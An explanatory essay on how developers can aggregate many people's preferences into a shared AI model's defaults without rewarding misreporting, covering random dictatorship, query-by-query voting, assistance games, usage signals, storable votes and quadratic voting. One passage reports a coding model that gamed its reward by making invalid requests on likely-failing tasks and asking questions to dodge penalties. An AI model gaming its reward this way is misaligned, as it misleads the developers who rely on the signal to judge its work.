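Here *d* is the number of features, and *κ* measures how badly an annotator's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. For example, if every pair contains two responses of equal length, the answers show nothing about how much the annotator likes long responses, and *κ* is very large. The welfare guarantee requires the comparisons to cover only the best model's behaviour, but the bound on the gain from lying requires them to cover every model that a lie could produce. Annotators can't change *κ* by lying, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers.

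Suppose there are ten features, *κ* is 1 and the constants are also 1. To keep the second part of the welfare loss at 0.1, each annotator has to make 1,000 × *k*² comparisons:

| Annotators | First part of the loss | Comparisons needed from each | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

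Adding annotators reduces the first part of the loss but increases the work each of them must do. One person would need more than 300 years to make a billion comparisons at ten seconds each.

The true requirement is probably much lower. The factor of *k* appears because the proof replaces the annotators' estimated weights with the true ones, one annotator at a time, and adds up the errors. But errors don't add up in a median. If every annotator's estimated weight for a feature is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many annotators there are. In the example, about 1,000 comparisons each might then be enough, which a paid annotator could finish in three hours.

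The first part of the loss, by contrast, can be worse than it looks. The proof relies on the median of people's weights approaching the average as more people take part. This happens if opinions spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −1. The average is −0.34, so the best model would have as little of the feature as possible. But the median is 0.1, so the algorithm gives the model as much of it as possible, and recruiting more annotators makes this mistake more likely.

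Neither guarantee means much for ordinary users, who rate only a few replies. Five comparisons can't determine ten weights, for example, so the developer learns nothing about some of a user's preferences, and the limit on the gain from lying becomes useless. The developer could pool the ratings of similar users and treat each group as one annotator. That would provide enough data, but someone would have to decide how to combine the ratings within each group, and members could have a reason to misreport their ratings.

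### Letting one random report decide

Random dictatorship, as economists call it, is a rule that picks one user's report at random and follows it. With *n* users, each report has a 1/*n* chance of deciding the outcome. This is Gibbard's scheme of drawing a ballot from a hat, and users always do best by reporting honestly. The rule requires no estimate of how much people care.

The chance that one user's report decides the outcome doesn't depend on what the others report, so it stays the same on lopsided questions, where one vote would rarely change a majority decision. With a million users, the chance is still too small to make a purely selfish user take part. A public-spirited user has more reason to report if their favourite is also better for other people than the average user's favourite.

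The main drawback of a random draw is that it rules out compromise. Suppose half of the users value default A at 1 and default C at 0, the other half value C at 1 and A at 0, and everyone values default B at 0.9. The draw produces A or C with equal probability, so the average user expects a value of 0.5. B can't win because nobody ranks it first. Everyone would be better off if they all agreed before the draw to submit B, but each user would then prefer to submit their own favourite.

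A single draw is also risky. If one user in 1,000 wants the model never to refuse anything, that preference has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming the default for everyone. Some other lotteries, such as maximal lotteries, take account of majority opinion but are not strategyproof.

### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues extended these rules to trained models. They consider a model that faces many queries, each with two possible responses, and assume that each user values a response as a weighted sum of its features. They summarise the model's behaviour by its impact, the average amount of each feature it delivers compared with choosing every response by coin toss. A user's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every user, even if they answer individual queries differently.

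Voting by issues is one family of strategyproof rules. For each query, the developer works out which response each user prefers and treats that preference as a vote. The developer can combine the votes by majority, by weighted vote or by any other method in which an additional vote for a response never makes it less likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind is strategyproof, and that if all users have the same preferences, the model does exactly what they want. Voting honestly is best for a user on each query, and therefore best overall, because the user's total welfare is the sum over queries. Exaggerating doesn't help because the rule counts only which response a user prefers, not how strongly.

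Such rules don't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem applies when people can have any preferences over complete outcomes. The rules assume that the value of the answer to one query doesn't depend on how the model answers another. This assumption is a serious restriction, and it fails in the example of the ten business plans, where praise was useful only if the model sometimes withheld it. Voting query by query could therefore produce the same flattery as training on thumbs ratings.

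### A lottery inside one model

Random dictatorship is a special case of voting by issues. The developer can draw a new user for each query and give the response that user prefers, instead of drawing one user to decide every response. Each user's expected welfare is the same either way, but with a new draw for each query, a single extreme user can't control the whole model.

The developer doesn't need to run the lottery while the model is in use. Suppose 70% of users prefer the longer response to a query and 30% prefer the shorter one. A model that gives the longer response 70% of the time delivers the same expected result as the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one set of model weights can reproduce the lottery's expected welfare for every user, across many queries and features at once. When users are unanimous, the model would have to give the preferred response with probability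 1, which training can approach but never reach.

Ordinary preference training sometimes leaves annotators no gain from misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, when the training queries match those the model later faces, this training has the same impact as answering each query by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each contributes the same share of the ratings on every query, the result is a random dictatorship among annotators.

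The new result applies to a model that chooses each response as often as the fitted rewards predict. Suppose the model in the 51/49 example faces each pair of responses equally often. A then wins 51% of its comparisons however its supporters rank B and C. If they falsely rank C above B, they only make the model choose C more often, which they don't want. The result no longer holds if the developer trains the model so strongly that it nearly always picks the response with the highest reward, which is why A's supporters could gain by pretending to dislike B in the earlier finding.

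The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that annotators sometimes choose the response they like less. If they do, they can still gain, even without stronger training, by choosing the response they prefer more consistently than they naturally would. For example, if one of 1,000 annotators would naturally choose brief responses 73% of the time but instead chooses them every time, the model gives brief responses about 0.03 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues count this as manipulation, but many people would call it careful rating. If every annotator does it, the result is again the random dictatorship.

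### How much the lottery loses

How much welfare random dictatorship can lose depends on how welfare is measured. If nobody places a negative value on any response, the rule achieves at least 1/*k* of the best possible total, because each of the *k* participants has a 1/*k* chance of getting their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so users can have negative welfare, and they proved that the loss then has no limit.

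Suppose 90 users value a change to the model at 1 each, and ten users value keeping the old behaviour at 10 each. Keeping the old behaviour is worth 100 in total, and the change is worth 90. Random dictatorship takes no account of how much the ten users care, so it makes the change with a probability of 90%, for an expected total of 91. That is 91% of the best result, but it is 4 less than the 95 expected from a coin toss, while the best result is 5 more.

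Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the effects using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators. In all four cases, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much it mattered.

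For language model responses, random dictatorship, ordinary preference training, and even the model with the highest total welfare would each have left some annotators worse off than a coin toss. When people chose consistently, welfare varied least between annotators under random dictatorship. These results are calculated from fitted preferences, with language model responses reduced to 15 features, so they don't show how a model trained this way would behave.

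### Limiting everyone's influence

Another approach limits how much any one report can affect the outcome, so that people have little to gain from lying. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed this in 2007, using differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A rule meets the standard at level *ε* if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^*ε*. When *ε* is 0.01, a lie can raise the value a person expects from the outcome by at most about 1%.

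In their method, each user reports a value between 0 and 1 for every option, and the developer makes a random choice with these probabilities:

probability of an option is proportional to exp(*ε* × total reported value / 2)

Suppose *ε* is 0.01 and two options have 51 and 49 supporters, who each value their own option at 1 and the other at 0. The more popular option wins only 50.25% of the time, so the rule is hardly better than a coin toss. With 510,000 supporters against 490,000, the more popular option is practically certain to win. With many users, the rule can therefore produce an accurate result while giving each user little incentive to lie.

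The limit applies to honest reports too, so the method gives users little reason to take part or to answer carefully. It also protects less well against groups, since 100 users who coordinate their reports can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e, or about 2.7.

### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Differential privacy reduces everyone's influence equally. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead let annotators earn influence over repeated rounds. In each round, annotators state how likely it is that one response is better than another, and the developer combines their answers using weights. The developer then learns which response was better and updates each weight:

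new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × average squared error)

The constant *α* controls how quickly inaccurate annotators lose influence. Because accuracy is measured by squared error, annotators do best by reporting what they believe. If an annotator believes that a response has a 60% chance of being better, reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24. Reporting 80% raises it to 0.28, and reporting 100% to 0.40.

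Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation*, the later and longer version of this work, gives an example. Suppose the developer gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to other reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. The annotator whose true belief is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, but 0.6 for reporting 80%.

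Over time, the combined answers become almost as accurate as the best annotator's, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. For *N* annotators and *T* rounds, the later paper limits the total error beyond the best annotator's to 3 × √(*T* × ln *N* / 2). With 100 annotators and weekly rounds, it takes more than six years for this limit to average less than 0.25 per round, the squared error from answering 50% every time. Simulations with five annotators were more encouraging, with the weights coming to reflect the annotators' accuracy within 100 rounds, although Hao and Duan had generated both the annotators' opinions and the correct answers at random.

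The method assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible, regardless of what they might use it for. An activist who cares about one topic could build up a large weight by answering honestly on everything else, then lie about that topic. Hao and Duan found that the median, too, stops producing honest reports if annotators want the developer to select their own report, because they then try to guess what everyone else will say.

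The method also needs a correct answer to measure reports against. The later paper's main example is a navigation app, which can check drivers' reports of congestion against data from road sensors. The paper acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. The earlier paper relies on customers' experience to reveal which response was better, but this doesn't work for a default that people disagree about. If 70% of customers prefer long answers, an annotator who likes short ones earns the most weight by reporting 70% for the long answer. That report is an honest forecast of customers' choices, but it leaves out the annotator's own preference.

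## Inferring preferences from what people do for themselves

A system can infer people's preferences from what they do in their own interest, rather than from what they say they want in votes and ratings. Anyone who wants to mislead such a system has to act against their own preferences for a while, and may lose more by doing so than they gain from the deception. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) worked out when the loss outweighs the gain.

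### One assistant for several people

The idea builds on the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot both act to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what is rewarding, so the robot learns by watching them. The person has no reason to mislead the robot, although they may choose an action that would not be best if they were acting alone, because it teaches the robot more.

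In a multi-principal assistance game, one assistant serves several people with different preferences. Each person cares only about their own reward, while the assistant tries to maximise the sum. The version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse has two phases:

1. **Work.** Each person acts for themselves and keeps the reward. The assistant sees the actions but not the rewards.
2. **Assistance.** The assistant infers what people want from their actions, then does something that affects everyone.

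The assistant's action is an indivisible outcome, which gives people a reason to mislead it. Each person's payoff is

*b* × (reward from own work) + (reward from the assistant's action)

where *b* is the weight of the person's own work relative to the assistant's action.

Suppose Farah and Gus share an office. Each chooses one kind of music and listens to it on headphones for *b* hours. An assistant then plays one kind aloud for an hour. Farah values an hour of jazz at 10, folk at 9 and opera at 0. Gus always listens to opera. The assistant assumes that folk listeners value folk at 10, opera listeners value opera at 8, jazz listeners value jazz at 6, and each values the other kinds at 0. It plays the kind with the highest total value under these assumptions.

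The assistant plays opera if Farah listens to jazz, and folk if she listens to folk. She therefore gains 9 in the shared hour by pretending to prefer folk, but loses 1 for every hour she listens on headphones.

| Hours on headphones | Farah's payoff if honest | Farah's payoff if she pretends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 45 + 9 = 54 |
| 9 | 90 + 0 = 90 | 81 + 9 = 90 |
| 12 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 108 + 9 = 117 |

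### When honesty is guaranteed

Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty is best for everyone, whatever the others do, if

*b* > *M*/*g*

Here *M* is the most that anyone can get from a single action, and *g* is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and a worse one. A false action loses a person at least *b* × *g*, and misleading the assistant can never gain them more than *M*, so no one benefits from lying when *b* × *g* is larger than *M*. In the office, *M* is 10 and *g* is 1, so the threshold is ten hours. Farah would stop lying after nine, but the guarantee has to hold for every rule the assistant might use and everything Gus might do.

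A game is "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of their total reward through their own actions. When *b* is 10 and a person's favourite action is worth *M*, they earn at least 10/11 (91%) of their total reward through their own actions. If everyone's favourite were worth twice their second choice, *b* would only have to exceed 2, and the share would be 67%.

The guarantee is safest when each person and the assistant take a single action. If the assistant takes 40 actions in a row, a person can gain up to 40 times as much by lying, so the threshold may have to rise accordingly. Ties are also a problem, because if Farah liked jazz and folk equally, she could choose whichever influenced the assistant more in her favour and enjoy her own choice just as much.

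The threshold also rises if people can mix honest and false actions. An earlier version of the work, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), covers an assistant that looks at each person's most common choice. Farah then has to listen to folk for only slightly more than half the time, so the guaranteed threshold doubles to 20 hours. If she spends 12 hours on headphones, she would lose 7 by listening to folk for seven of them but would still gain 9.

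Below the threshold, the loss in people's own work still prevents some lies. Suppose three people each choose one of three options in their own work, and the assistant takes the most popular option, breaking ties at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. If people give their own work no weight, a third of all possible sets of values give a person a reason to lie in some situation. If they give it as much weight as the assistant's action, only a ninth do. For example, suppose someone has values of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the other two people have chosen the second and third options. Switching to the second option would break a three-way tie and gain this person about 0.02 from the assistant's action, but they would lose 0.25 in their own work. In the same situation, someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would gain about 0.12 and lose only 0.05, so they would still lie.

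### Why the impossibility result no longer applies

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people care only about which outcome wins, so they lose nothing by the act of making a false report. In the office, people report their preferences by listening to an hour of music, and what they lose by doing so depends on their real taste. Farah loses 1 by listening to an hour of folk, while a real folk lover loses nothing. VCG payments also make lying expensive, but someone has to calculate and collect them.

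Above the threshold, every rule is strategyproof, including bad ones. The assistant learns each person's favourite action but not how much they value the alternatives. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that even infinite data on strategic players' actions can't in general reveal their complete rewards, though watching the same people in different environments can help.

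Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the assistant could reward each person only the first time they choose a given option. People who prefer earlier rewards would then choose the options in order from best to worst, revealing their whole ranking. With *m* options, the method's distortion grows no faster than about √(*m* × log *m*).

The theorem seems to have had little direct follow-up. The 2026 survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* lists later work on people who report strategically to influence a shared model. Two examples are Sun and colleagues, who charge participants, and Hao and Duan, who give more weight to accurate annotators. In both, people can report anything at no loss to themselves unless the designer adds an incentive to be honest.

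### Simulated paths and a real chatbot

Fickinger and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with two people and a robot on a small grid. Each person took a path that collected rewards, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both paths. The robot matched the average features of the paths, so a person could gain by exaggerating, as users can when a developer takes the mean of their requests. A program very quickly found false paths that benefited the person taking them, which suggests that the difficulty of working out a lie offers little protection. When a person's own path had more than 100 times the weight of the robot's, honesty was the best strategy and social welfare rose significantly. In the earlier version, one simulated person gained by lying when the other wanted very different things, but not when their tastes were similar.

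Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. But choosing folk music makes Farah worse off because she prefers jazz, whereas the risk of losing a job deters people from posting offensive comments whether or not they mean them. That risk would also hide unpopular opinions that people really hold.

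### Edits, retries and accepted suggestions

Some developers already train shared models on what users do in the course of their own work. Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the next change to a program. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its training signal: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

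0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when users are at least 25% likely to accept it. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Users' corrections can also supply comparisons. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes treating the corrected text as preferred to the model's original, with data from one user or many.

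These signals resemble the work phase of the assistance game. A programmer keeps a good suggestion because she needs the code, so she gives feedback without extra effort and has a reason to choose carefully. Free riding is usually a problem for public goods, but here people contribute by doing something they would do anyway.

The collegial condition is harder to meet. A shared model may act for months on what it has learned, so the total reward that depends on its behaviour can be far larger than the reward from one edit. The share of reward that people earn through their own work also falls as models do more of the work for them. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours between users' replies.

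### When millions share the outcome

With many users, honesty doesn't require people to earn most of their reward themselves, because each person also has less to gain from lying. If a false action can change the default only with some small probability, it pays only when

cost of the false action < (chance that it changes the default) × (value of the change)

Suppose a programmer accepts a suggestion she doesn't want, to make the model produce more like it by default. Deleting the code takes her ten seconds, worth about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour, and the new default would be worth $100 to her. If her chance of deciding the default is one divided by the number of users, the expected gain from lying is $10 in a team of ten and a hundredth of a cent among a million users. Above about 1,800 users, the gain is less than the value of her time. The small influence that gives users little reason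 to vote therefore also gives them little reason to distort what they do for themselves.

The protection is weaker if people act together. Suppose 1,000 of the million users accept the unwanted suggestion and jointly have a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the default. Each can expect to gain 10 cents for 5.6 cents of effort. But each would do better by leaving the work to the other 999, so the campaign has its own free-rider problem and needs members who care about the cause or about each other.

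Fans of a musician may be such a group, and they can lose almost nothing by taking false actions. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) examines fans who place a song at chosen positions in their own playlists to influence a music service's recommendations. The study tested this on Spotify users' playlists with a model that the streaming service Deezer uses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. As with ratings on rarely rated questions, a small group can have a large effect where there is little other data.

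People also have more reason to adapt their behaviour when it affects their own service. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 657 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told some that the player would learn their taste and later recommend songs to them, and told the others it would learn what people in general like. Both groups heard random songs during the sessions. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

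Participants also responded to what they believed the algorithm measured. Those told that it paid more attention to likes and dislikes used these buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it paid more attention to listening time. The extra ratings may have been honest, but nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. People have a similar reason to adapt their behaviour with a chatbot that remembers them. If the developer also uses these conversations to train the shared model, behaviour that people meant to influence only their own chatbot will influence everyone's.

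### What people do and what they want

Even when nobody is trying to influence the model, usage can be a poor guide to what people want. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on what its users did after each reply. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. They compared three versions with the same chatbot without a reward model:

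| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, so a developer using only one of these measures would have chosen a different model depending on which one they used. Irvine and colleagues aimed for engagement and treated both measures as signs of it, but neither shows whether people were glad afterwards that they had spent their time this way.

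Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied people whose immediate impulses conflict with their considered preferences. They showed that maximising engagement can then fail to maximise what people gain, though the two don't always conflict. Fickinger and colleagues' theorem can't correct this, because it assumes that people's actions serve their real interests. If someone talks to a flattering chatbot until three in the morning and regrets it, the assistant would still treat the late night as strong evidence of a preference, because the person lost sleep to keep talking.

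A chatbot can also change what its users want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a single person whose preferences may change from one round to the next. Its learning guarantees don't cover preferences that respond to earlier rounds, and it proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in that case.

The trained model may exploit the signal even if users behave honestly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to another program, so the model learned to make such requests on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they need working code. That argument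 is less reassuring for advice or companionship, where users may not find out that a reply was bad.

Counting users also hides how much each of them cares. When OpenAI cited GPT-4o's low daily use as a reason to retire it, someone who selected the model out of habit counted as much as someone who was deeply attached to it. How much people give up to keep using something could show the difference.

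Leaving a service is inconvenient, so it is fairly credible evidence that a person is unhappy with it, but it doesn't show why. It also changes who supplies the data. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users prefer long answers and 400 prefer short ones. If 200 of those who prefer short answers leave because the answers are too long, the share of users who prefer long answers rises from 60% to 75%. A developer who trains only on current users' behaviour would then have more reason to keep the answers long.

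## Vote budgets spread over many questions

People who stop using a chatbot give up something they value, which shows that they care but not what they care about. A limited budget of votes can show both, because anyone who uses votes on one question has fewer left for the others and so has a reason to save them for what matters most. The budget only works if it covers several questions. When a company has a single default to settle, one side has to lose, but with a hundred defaults each user can give way on some and prevail on others.

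### Two people and two defaults

Suppose Hana and Ivo share a model, and the developer has to decide whether answers list their sources and whether they use emoji. Hana wants both and Ivo wants neither, but they care to different degrees:

| Default | Value of winning to Hana | Value of winning to Ivo | One vote per question | Two votes to divide freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List sources | 9 | 3 | 1–1, coin toss | Hana wins 2–0 |
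| Use emoji | 2 | 8 | 1–1, coin toss | Ivo wins 2–0 |

With yes-or-no votes, both questions tie, so each person can expect 5.5, half of their total value. If they can divide two votes as they like, Hana puts both on sources and Ivo puts both on emoji. Hana then gets 9 and Ivo gets 8. Neither can do better by dividing their votes differently, whatever the other does.

The budget shows which question matters more to each person, but not which person cares more. If Ivo valued winning each question only a hundredth as much, he would still put both votes on emoji and win, although he would gain 0.08 and Hana would lose 2. The budget also achieves nothing if both care most about sources, because they then tie 2–2 on that question.

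### Storing votes for later

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for committees, which often don't know what they will have to decide next. She had in mind the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which meets every month to decide on interest rates. Each member has one regular vote per decision and a stock of bonus votes to use at any time, and the side with more votes wins. Members learn how much they care about a proposal only when it comes up, so they have to weigh it against proposals they haven't seen yet. A company that revises its model's rules several times a year could use the same system.

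*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) reports an experiment with 182 students at two Californian universities. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row, with one bonus vote for each proposal. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned that value in money when the vote went their way.

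The best strategy can be hard to work out. With two voters and two proposals, a voter does best to use both bonus votes on the first proposal if its value to them is more than 50, for or against, and otherwise to save both for the second. Few students followed the theory exactly, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake. That was enough to get them, on average, 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting.

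The gain depended on group size. Casella and colleagues measured how much better each method did than tossing a coin whenever people disagreed. On this measure, storable votes beat ordinary votes by 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but did 3% worse in groups of three. Two people who disagree always tie under ordinary voting, so storable votes can help them a lot. Storable votes create a new problem in groups of three, where ordinary voting never produces a tie. Everyone uses up their remaining votes on the last proposal, so a member who has saved several can defeat the other two even if that member barely cares about the result.

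In theory, storable votes do better than ordinary votes once a group is large enough, whether the number of voters is odd or even. But the advantage may be small, because in the model everyone's values come from the same symmetrical range, so the larger side usually has more at stake in total. Vote budgets help more when a minority cares much more than the majority. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, argue that storable votes can then give minorities more power without lowering total welfare.

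### Rationing strong claims

A developer could also ask people directly how much they care, but limit how often they can claim to care a lot. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (*Econometrica*, 2007) that this can remove almost all of the harm from misreporting.

In the first example, two people choose between two options. Each person is equally likely to be strongly for, weakly for, weakly against or strongly against the second option, and winning is worth 2 to someone with a strong preference and 1 to someone with a weak one. If the organiser asks about a single decision, everyone claims to care strongly, so the best available rule is an ordinary vote with a coin toss for ties. On average, one decision in eight then goes to the person who cares less.

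Now suppose there are 100 such decisions, and each person must give each of the four answers exactly 25 times. The organiser treats the answers as true and picks the option with the higher total value. If the other person answers honestly, a strong claim wins a decision 25 percentage points more often than a weak one. Someone who moves a strong claim from a decision worth 2 to a decision worth 1 therefore loses 0.5 on the first and gains 0.25 on the second, on average.

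Sometimes the quota forces people to lie. A person may be strongly for the second option on 30 of the decisions, but the quota allows that answer only 25 times. In this example, about 7% of answers would have to be false on average with 100 decisions, but only about 0.7% with 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions.

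The general theorem covers any number of people and options. It makes five assumptions:

- The decisions are copies of the same problem, and a person's preferences on one are independent of their preferences on the others and of everyone else's preferences.
- The organiser knows how often each preference occurs.
- A person's value for an outcome depends only on their own preferences.
- A person's total value is the sum of the values of the separate decisions.
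- The rule the organiser wants to carry out is efficient, meaning that no other rule would give someone a higher expected value without giving someone else a lower one.

As the number of decisions grows, the proportion of wrong decisions falls towards zero in an equilibrium where people lie only when the quota forces them to. Someone who is as truthful as the quota allows can also expect nearly the intended value, whatever the others do. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because small gains from lying may remain, but the method needs no VCG payments or other money.

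Groups can't gain much by coordinating either. With more than two people, the organiser checks whether anyone's answers line up with other people's more often than chance would explain, and replaces suspicious answers with random ones. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the main theorem still holds.

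The first two assumptions are hard to meet for a chatbot. A user who dislikes long answers will probably dislike them in medicine, law and cooking, so these preferences aren't independent. The quota is also set for a typical user. A blind user may have strong views on far more defaults than the average user, and would have to report many of them as weak.

### Paying the square of the number of votes

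Quadratic voting lets people cast as many votes as they like on a question, but *v* votes cost *v*², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Quadratic voting and the public good* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) traces the idea to work on public goods by Groves and Ledyard in 1977 and by Hylland and Zeckhauser.

Squaring the number of votes makes the price of each additional vote rise at a steady rate. The second vote adds 3 to the total cost, the third adds 5 and the fourth adds 7. Suppose that each additional vote raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who values winning at $400 then values a vote at $4, so they buy two votes and stop before the third, which would cost $5. Someone who values winning three times as much, at $1,200, values a vote at $12, so they buy six votes, which is also three times as many.

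In general, a person stops buying when the next vote costs as much as it is worth:

2 × *v* = *p* × *u*, so *v* = *p* × *u*/2

Here *u* is the value a person places on winning, and *p* is how much one more vote raises the chance of winning. If *p* is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to *u*, so the side with the higher total value wins. Three users who each value a change at $400 would buy six votes between them, while one opponent who would lose $1,600 from it would buy eight.

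Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost $1, both people in the example would want to buy as many as they could afford. If *v* votes cost *v*³, someone who cared three times as much would buy only about 1.7 times as many.

But *p* is not exactly the same for everyone. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) worked out how people would vote if each took everyone else's strategy into account. They proved that the proportion of possible welfare lost still falls to zero as the number of voters grows. They assumed that there are two options, people pay with money, and each person's value comes independently from the same known, limited range. They also assumed that near a tie the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other.

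The theorem also implies that, with many voters, most people would buy only a small fraction of a vote. If the two sides have equally much at stake on average, the number of votes each person buys is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of voters. With a million users, someone who would gain about $2 from winning would buy about a seventieth of a vote and pay a fiftieth of a cent. If one side has more at stake on average, each person would buy only about a millionth of a vote. The winning margin then stays about the same size however many people vote, so an opponent with an extreme amount at stake may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl show that the chance of this is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

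Paying with money gives rich people more influence, as VCG payments do. In *Quadratic Voting* (2018), Lalley and Weyl describe a version in which people spend "voice credits" instead. Suppose a user has 100 credits for two equally close questions and cares a third more about the first. Casting eight votes on the first and six on the second uses 64 + 36 = 100 credits and matches the user's priorities. As with Hana and Ivo, however, equal budgets hide differences in how much people care overall. A user who hardly cares about either question also spends all 100 credits, because they have no other use. The 2014 theorem covers a single question and real money, so it doesn't guarantee that a credit system over many questions picks the best outcomes.

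In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) compared the two kinds of vote budget using Californians' views on four proposals prepared for the 2016 state ballot. They simulated 10,000 sets of elections from each of two samples. According to *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, the discussion paper on the study, both methods let minorities win some votes and gave higher expected welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting had the higher average welfare of the two, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake.

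### What Colorado's legislators did with 100 tokens

In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had $40 million to fund more than 100 bills that would cost over $120 million in total, the Colorado Sun reported. The year before, each Democrat had received 15 votes to give to 15 different bills. Chris Hansen, who later chaired the appropriations committee, said this had produced a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals.

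According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 legislators used quadratic voting, each with 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Nobody put all their tokens on one bill, and many spread them thinly, since a first vote on a bill takes only one token. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin, and Hansen said that the favourites stood out clearly from the rest.

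The result was advisory, and party leaders still had a large say in which bills received money. They funded some bills that had ranked low, including a reform of the sales tax system. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their tokens because those bills would get funding anyway. The formula predicts this, since votes depend on *p* as well as *u*. But a low total can therefore indicate either weak support for a bill or an expectation that it will be funded anyway.

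The trial can't show that quadratic voting led to better choices, because nobody knows what the same legislators would have chosen by another method. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who led that process, said it had reached a similar outcome more simply.

The method still spread. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes further polls by both parties' senators and by state agencies between 2020 and 2023. The foundation promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software, so it has an interest in the method's success, but it acknowledges that the governor's office didn't adopt some of the agencies' results.

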